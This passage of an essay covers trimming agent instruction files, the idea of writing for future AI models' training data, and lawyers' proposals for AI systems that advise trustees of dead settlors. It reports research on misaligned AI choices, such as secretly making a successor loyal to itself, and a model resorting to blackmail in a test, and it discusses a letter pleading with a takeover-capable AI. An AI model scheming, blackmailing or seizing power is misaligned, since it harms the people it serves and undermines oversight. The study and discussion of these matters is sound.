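Emphasis may not have the same effect on a newer model either. Some developers wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST" to make older models use a tool often enough. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that such wording may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often. OpenAI warns that "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6 too brief, because it already writes less than its predecessor. If a maintainer adds capitals until the current model follows an instruction, a later model may overapply it.

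Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend shorter instructions for newer models. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports cutting more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on the company's coding tests. The old prompt limited code comments to one short line because older models often wrote incorrect ones. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code. OpenAI reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding tests. Both companies were testing their own prompts, which are mostly about general behaviour, so the results don't show that a project can cut its AGENTS.md as deeply.

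Anthropic has added a command, `claude doctor`, to help users trim their instruction files, and it advises them to leave out what Claude can learn from the repository. An editor following this advice could delete the maintainer's line about cents because the code already stores whole numbers, but the reason for storing them that way isn't in the code. It is safer to remove one group of instructions at a time and repeat the same tests, as OpenAI suggests.

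### Writing for models that do not exist yet

Text can also influence later models by entering their training data. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better, and these changes can affect its behaviour even when the original text isn't in its context. If the maintainer's repository is public, her line may become a tiny part of a future model's training data.

The best-known argument for writing with future models in mind comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in 2024. Branwen compares writing online to voting on what future AI will be like. Models learn by predicting text, so they learn almost nothing about values that nobody has written down. He therefore tries to record his preferences and judgments, which an AI couldn't work out for itself, instead of facts that it could. He also hopes his writing will preserve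 something of himself.

The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* reports his further argument that future models may learn partly from text that earlier models generate, so an idea that gets in early could affect everything that follows. The article leaves open whether this influence would grow with each generation or fade as models rely less on human ideas.

In *Writing For The AIs*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that a good essay for atheism would make future models more likely to be atheists. He expects companies to train their models to be neutral about religion whatever the essays say. Without such training, a model might average all the opinions it has read, and his essay would count for little among thousands of years of writing on the subject. Or it might reason through the question independently, in which case a superintelligent model could go far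 beyond his argument. An essay would matter only if the model could be swayed by arguments but could not yet produce better ones itself.

Alexander also worries about what would happen if he succeeded. He wonders how far his "dead hand" should reach into his descendants' lives if, for example, everyone in the year 3000 wanted to abolish love. This is the old objection to dead-hand control, applied to opinions instead of property.

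### How training documents changed behaviour

Experiments support Branwen on the mechanism and Alexander on the quantity. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then asked each version thousands of questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers wanted. In one question, an AI could secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

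For two versions, the researchers had other models write millions of documents in which AIs behaved either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and covered situations from only some of the questions.

| Training text | Misaligned choices on questions the documents covered | On other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
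| Added documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples thus changed answers even to questions they didn't cover. Their effect also lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

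The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the same later training, the version that had read them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary version. Reading about bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding such documents in other ways did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices. An author who gets text into training data therefore can't be sure whether it will make a model more or less likely to behave as the text describes.

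The quantities are discouraging for a single writer. The added documents came to about 5.5 billion tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes. At roughly 7,000 tokens for an essay of 5,000 words, that is nearly 800,000 essays:

5,500,000,000 / 7,000 ≈ 786,000

Tice and colleagues also got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of this training, so text doesn't have to come early in a model's training to matter. The study didn't test Branwen's idea that influence passes from one generation of models to the next. Its models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and they only had to choose between two written answers, which is easier than behaving well during a long task.

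Anthropic found something similar in its own models. Training on documents about the principles it sets for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved results on tests that looked nothing like them. Showing the model examples of the right behaviour was often not enough, and teaching it to explain why some actions were better helped more. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company also thinks internet text about evil AIs was the main reason an earlier model resorted to blackmail in a test, which would mean that some writers have influenced AI without intending to.

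### Letters to future AIs

Some people address future AIs directly. Kanad Chakrabarti (2025), who is not the Chakrabarti who tracked deletions from instruction files, revised a letter that James Miller and three co-authors published in 2023. The letter asks any AI powerful enough to replace humanity to spare it, and Chakrabarti hopes the letter will enter training data.

The letter appeals mainly to the AI's own interests. Humanity might be useful later, and keeping it alive could take fewer resources than bringing it back. The AI might be in a simulation that tests its intentions. Other powerful beings might judge it by how it treated its makers. Chakrabarti admits that the reader may be able to refute all of this and calls the effort probably "quixotic".

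Alexander's objection applies more strongly to the letter than to the documents in the training experiment. Those documents influenced a small model through repetition, while the letter is meant to persuade a reader far more capable than its author. There seems to be no published test of whether the letter has affected any model. Chakrabarti wants people and AIs to be able to amend it over time, much as a settlor might let trustees change some terms, but an amendment wouldn't reach a model already trained on the old version.

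### Repository text and training text compared

| | Text in a repository | Text in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The author chooses the words and the file, and the harness decides whether to load them | The model's maker decides what to include, how often, and what training comes afterwards |
| Dilution | The text competes with everything else in one agent's context | The text competes with hundreds of billions of tokens or more |
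| Reversibility | One commit removes it for later sessions | The author can't remove it from a model that has already learned from it |

The repository is a better choice than training for almost anything specific that one person wants. Training can affect every user of a model, including those whose projects have no instruction file, but that wide an effect is mostly available to the companies that train models and to large numbers of people who write the same thing.

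Many programmers have written that money should be stored as whole numbers, and models have probably learned the habit from them. That would explain why Sonnet 5 passed Giampieri's money tasks without being given a rule, although his experiment doesn't show where the model learned this. Training can in this way make the maintainer's line unnecessary, even if her own text had no particular influence on the model.

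A learned habit can also outlast its usefulness. If her successor switches the program to hundredths of a cent, a model that learned to write cents may keep doing so. The successor can correct AGENTS.md in one commit, but the new line has to override the habit in every session, at least until the model changes again.

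## AI systems as trustees for dead settlors

Neither the brother with the flooded house nor the agent with the outdated line about cents can ask the author what she would want now. Some lawyers have proposed that a settlor train an AI system on her wishes while she is alive. After her death, the system would advise the trustees, or decide for them, as she would have done.

### How such a system would work

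Schafer (2010), in *ZombAIs*, set out an early version of the idea. Researchers had tried to build a computer that could interpret laws like a judge, but they had too few decisions to train it on, and experts disagreed about which decisions were right. Schafer saw that a will largely avoids both problems, because its author is the authority on what she meant and can answer as many practice questions as she likes. He compares this to speech recognition software that one person trains on her own voice. The procedure has four steps:

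1. The owner answers standard questions and moral problems, such as whether she would save a relative or a friend from a burning building.
2. The system predicts her answers to new questions, and she marks the predictions right or wrong.
3. She decides when it is good enough to represent her.
4. After her death, a judge or trustee asks it about a case that her will doesn't settle.

In Schafer's example, a man leaves property to "my grandchildren", and after his death the family discovers a grandchild born outside marriage. The system would predict whether he would have included the child.

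In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) describes a newer version, called settlor-trained artificial intelligence, that he developed with fellow lawyer David Hirsch. It would draw on the settlor's emails, text messages, social media posts and journals, and her answers to hypothetical questions. A developer could use this material to adjust a language model's weights, or leave the weights alone and have software put the relevant writings into the model's context. With the second method, the settlor's writings would steer a later model the same way the maintainer's line in AGENTS.md does.

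Murphy describes roles the system could have, ranging from adviser to main decision-maker. One is trust protector, someone outside the trusteeship who oversees it and may have a veto.

| Role | What the system would do | Who could sell the trust's property |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Answer the trustee's questions | The trustee |
| Co-decision-maker | Share decisions with human trustees | The trustees and the system together |
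| Holder of a veto | Block certain decisions | The trustee, unless the system objects |
| Main decision-maker | Give directions that a human carries out | The system, in effect |

### What present law allows

Software can't currently be a trustee. Murphy says that most American states accept only individuals and certain entities, such as banks and trust companies, partly because nobody can sue a program or hold it liable. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about estate trustees in Ontario, where the legal definition of a "person" covers corporations but not AI systems.

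Murphy suggests making a limited liability company the trustee. Its operating agreement would require its human manager to follow the AI system's directions. This may not work everywhere, since Murphy says many states accept only particular kinds of company. He also suggests naming the system as a trust director, which would let it instruct the trustee. But Utah Code's *Uniform Directed Trust Act* (2025) defines a director's power as one that the trust's terms grant to "a person", so the system would first have to count as a person.

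In *AI and trusteeship*, Brown reaches a similar conclusion about English law. Trustees may delegate some functions, but the rules presuppose that the delegate is a legal person who can bear responsibility. Software may therefore keep the accounts or calculate each beneficiary's share, but the trustee must make the real choices and answer for them. Brown is replying to scholars such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks that AI, assisted by human protectors, could become an acceptable trustee, cheaper and more consistent than a human one.

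These rules restrict who can hold the office or its powers, but a human trustee can still consult such a system, as he might read a letter of wishes, provided he makes up his own mind. If the system has more power than this, the settlor may keep too much control through it. Murphy warns that the trust may then count as part of her taxable estate or fail to protect its assets from creditors.

### A ban on selling a map company

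Suppose Ruth owns a company that prints road maps. She leaves it in trust for her children and grandchildren, along with $2 million in other investments, and forbids the trustee ever to sell it. Fifteen years after her death, hardly anyone buys paper maps. The company loses $400,000 a year, which the trust covers from the investments, so they will last about five years:

2,000,000 / 400,000 = 5

As a business the company is now worthless, but a buyer offers $300,000 for its warehouse.

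Ruth's written terms don't cover the trustee's question, because she never imagined that people would stop buying maps. The main argument for a settlor-trained system is that it could fill this gap by taking the losses into account and predicting what she would have decided. Murphy makes the same argument about Pulitzer's *World* and Buck's gift to Marin County. In *The Fifth Inheritance*, Annino (2026) adds that families lose a founder's judgment as well as the founder, and gives "Should we sell the company?" as a question heirs might ask.

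But training may not settle the question either. Suppose Ruth answered several questions about selling while the company was doing well. At least two rules fit everything she said:

| Question | Ruth's answer | Rule: never sell | Rule: keep the company while it supports the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you sell to a rival for twice the company's value? | No | No | No |
| Would you sell to help a grandson buy a house? | No | No | No |
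| Would you sell if profits fell by half? | No | No | No |
| Would you sell after five years of losses? | Never asked | No | Yes |

Ruth would have approved a system that had learned either rule, because both rules fit all her answers, but they lead to opposite advice in the one case that matters. A high score in Schafer's second step shows only that a system can predict answers to the sort of question the owner thought of. If Ruth had thought of the last question, she could have written an exception into the trust.

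This weakens the argument for the system but doesn't defeat it. Ruth could answer hundreds of questions in a few evenings, but a trust with hundreds of exceptions would be unmanageable. Her records might also help indirectly. An email explaining that she once closed a shop because it was losing money would be some evidence for the second rule.

The system would add little in this case, because a court would probably allow the sale anyway, as Foley did for Pulitzer's sons. It would be more useful if the company broke even and employed forty people in Ruth's home town. Nothing would then threaten the trust's purpose, but the trustee would have to weigh the family's income against the jobs, and Ruth's letters might contain evidence of how she would have chosen.

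Brown doubts that AI could handle even the details of a sale. English trustees must normally get the best price, but they may sometimes refuse a higher offer, for instance because the bidder is in financial trouble, and he thinks AI can't make such judgments. His claim about ability is unconvincing, since a current model can take a bidder's finances into account if someone supplies them. His point about responsibility is stronger, because no program, however capable, could repay the loss from a bad sale.

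### Whose answer the trustee would get

When the trustee asks whether to sell, the answer might be a prediction of what Ruth said, a prediction of what she would say now, or an inference that only the latest model makes.

An answer about what Ruth said is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare it with her letters, but it adds the least to the written ban. Her letters may also be less reliable than the ban, which she signed after taking legal advice. If she told her employees at a Christmas party that she would never sell, she may only have wanted to reassure them.

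What Ruth would say now is closer to what the trustee needs, but it could mean what she would say as she was when she died, given this year's accounts, or what she would say after fifteen more years of life, in which she might have lost interest in the company. Schafer's design assumes that a person's values stay the same and only the circumstances change, an assumption he calls "highly unrealistic". *On Living and Undead Wills* (Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja, 2020) describes a system that goes on learning after its owner's death. It would keep up with events, but Ruth could no longer mark its answers, so whatever it learned from would come from other people. If it learned from her grandchildren's reactions, it might gradually come to predict what they wanted to hear.

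The answer may also change because the model has changed. Suppose that in March the system recommends keeping the company, and in September, after an upgrade, it recommends selling, although the letters and accounts are the same and nobody has learned anything new about Ruth. Guo found a shift in standards between model versions, which makes this plausible. The trustee could keep the old version running, if its maker allowed it, but its information about the world would become increasingly out of date.

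Ruth could reduce the problem by leaving a sealed list of questions with her own answers, which each new version would have to match before it replaced the old one. The list would catch only large changes. Two versions that each match 95 of 100 yes-or-no answers can still disagree with each other on ten of them, and the list doesn't limit how often they disagree on questions Ruth never answered.

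### The rule of the dead over the living

Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, opposes using AI systems as trustees for dead settlors. He argues that they would let the dead rule the living by creating a new kind of perpetuity, in which families can't sell property and wealth becomes extremely concentrated. The reformers who weakened the rule against perpetuities didn't anticipate a technology that could keep acting on a person's intentions after death, so he urges lawmakers to reconsider those reforms.

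Ruth's case partly contradicts him. Her written ban already prevents a sale unless a court steps in, so replacing it with a system that recommended selling would make the company easier to sell and give her family more freedom. But the family would lose freedom if the system replaced a trustee's discretion. Suppose Ruth's terms let the trustee pay for "education", and a granddaughter wants to train as a circus performer. A human trustee would talk to her and decide. A settlor-trained system could predict Ruth's opinion on that and every later question, so the living would lose the freedom that gaps in a document usually leave them.

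Such control could also avoid the dead hand paradox, because a system that adapted its answers could keep detailed restrictions workable as circumstances changed. That flexibility makes the idea attractive, but it would also remove one of the main ways the living have escaped the wishes of the dead.

Restoring the rule against perpetuities would set a time limit, but Ruth's system could still direct her family for about a century. The rule's original reasoning, that a settlor should control only what she could judge, suggests a better limit. The system might have plenty of information about a great-grandchild born after Ruth's death, but Ruth never had an opinion of that child for it to predict.

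Lam's argument against letting the dead vote applies only in part. An AI system could learn about the company's losses even though Ruth can't, but she still wouldn't suffer if its advice turned out badly.

A more accurate system could be worse for some beneficiaries. Annino notes how much the law has changed in its treatment of adopted children, same-sex couples and children born outside marriage. If the man in Schafer's example disapproved of children born outside marriage, a system that accurately followed his wishes would exclude his grandchild. Schafer doubts that society should always carry out the true wishes of the dead, and thinks that whoever interprets a will should also consider the needs of the present.

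Limiting the AI system to an advisory role would not fully protect the living either. Annino imagines a family meeting where someone asks what grandmother would have done, the AI system answers, and the room falls silent. Annino's concern is whether "anyone feels free to disagree". According to their law firm, McGuireWoods, Murphy and Hirsch concluded that a settlor could probably name such a system as a decision-maker if humans oversaw it, but they left open whether anyone should.

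### Who could correct the system

In Schafer's design, the owner's judgment is the only standard for a correct answer, and that standard is lost when she dies. People could still find some errors afterwards, such as outdated accounts or a quotation that isn't in Ruth's letters, and they might also discover tampering. Schafer worries that someone could hack the system and control it while it still appeared to speak for its owner, and a buyer who wanted the warehouse cheaply might try to add a forged email to Ruth's records. But if the facts are right and the records are genuine, nobody can prove that the system has misjudged what Ruth would want.

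Murphy relies on the company's human manager to guard against errors, but the operating agreement also requires the manager to follow the system's directions. He can't correct errors if he must follow every direction, but if he may refuse any direction he disagrees with, he is close to an ordinary trustee. A workable compromise would let him refuse directions that rest on factual errors and take other doubts to a court.

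The law on directed trusts could make matters worse. Under the uniform act, whoever holds the power to direct a decision bears the main responsibility for it, and a trustee who follows the direction is normally liable only for wilful misconduct. If a state let software hold that power, the grandchildren could not sue anyone who bore the main responsibility. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, warns of such a gap in accountability as families adopt AI while trust law weakens.

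Brown notes that English trustees don't have to disclose the reasons for their decisions, so Ruth's grandchildren might not learn that the trustee had used an AI system. To challenge the system's advice properly, they would need to know the model version, the exact question and the material it drew on. Disclosing that material would expose Ruth's private messages, which Murphy expects could become part of the record in any dispute.

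A court seems best placed to deal with all this. When a judge has to consider a settlor's probable intent, the system's prediction could be evidence of it, alongside testimony from people who knew Ruth. The judge could have experts reword the question, remove single letters and try earlier versions of the model. The advice to sell would deserve some weight if it stayed the same through all these changes, but very little if it depended on one letter or one version.

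### Trusts for AI companions

A settlor may also want her money to keep an AI system running for its own sake. Crawford thinks current law most likely permits trusts for the perpetual upkeep of AI companions, which are programs that people talk to as friends or partners. The trustee in such a trust would be human, and the AI system would take the place of the beneficiary.

A companion can't sue, so the trust would need a human enforcer, like the one in Simmons's design for Willa Cather's letters. Crawford treats these trusts as an extreme example of a wider shift in trust law from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out whatever settlors want. She also proposes limits on how long purpose trusts may last and how much property they may tie up.

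Both limits matter more for a companion than for a pet. A trust for a dog ends when the dog dies, but a program has no natural lifespan. It may also need far less money than its owner leaves. Suppose a man leaves $1 million for a companion that costs $2,000 a year to run. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, the amount needed to pay for it forever is:

2,000 / 0.04 = 50,000

A cap at that level would release $950,000 to his relatives or to charity.

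The enforcer would also need a way to tell whether the trustee was following the terms. If the companion's maker retires the model, the trustee could move the saved conversations to a new one, which might respond quite differently. A court could hardly check whether the trustee had followed an instruction to "keep her as she was." The owner could instead require the trustee to preserve the conversations and use the original model for as long as its maker offers it, and specify in advance whether the trust should then end or continue with another model.
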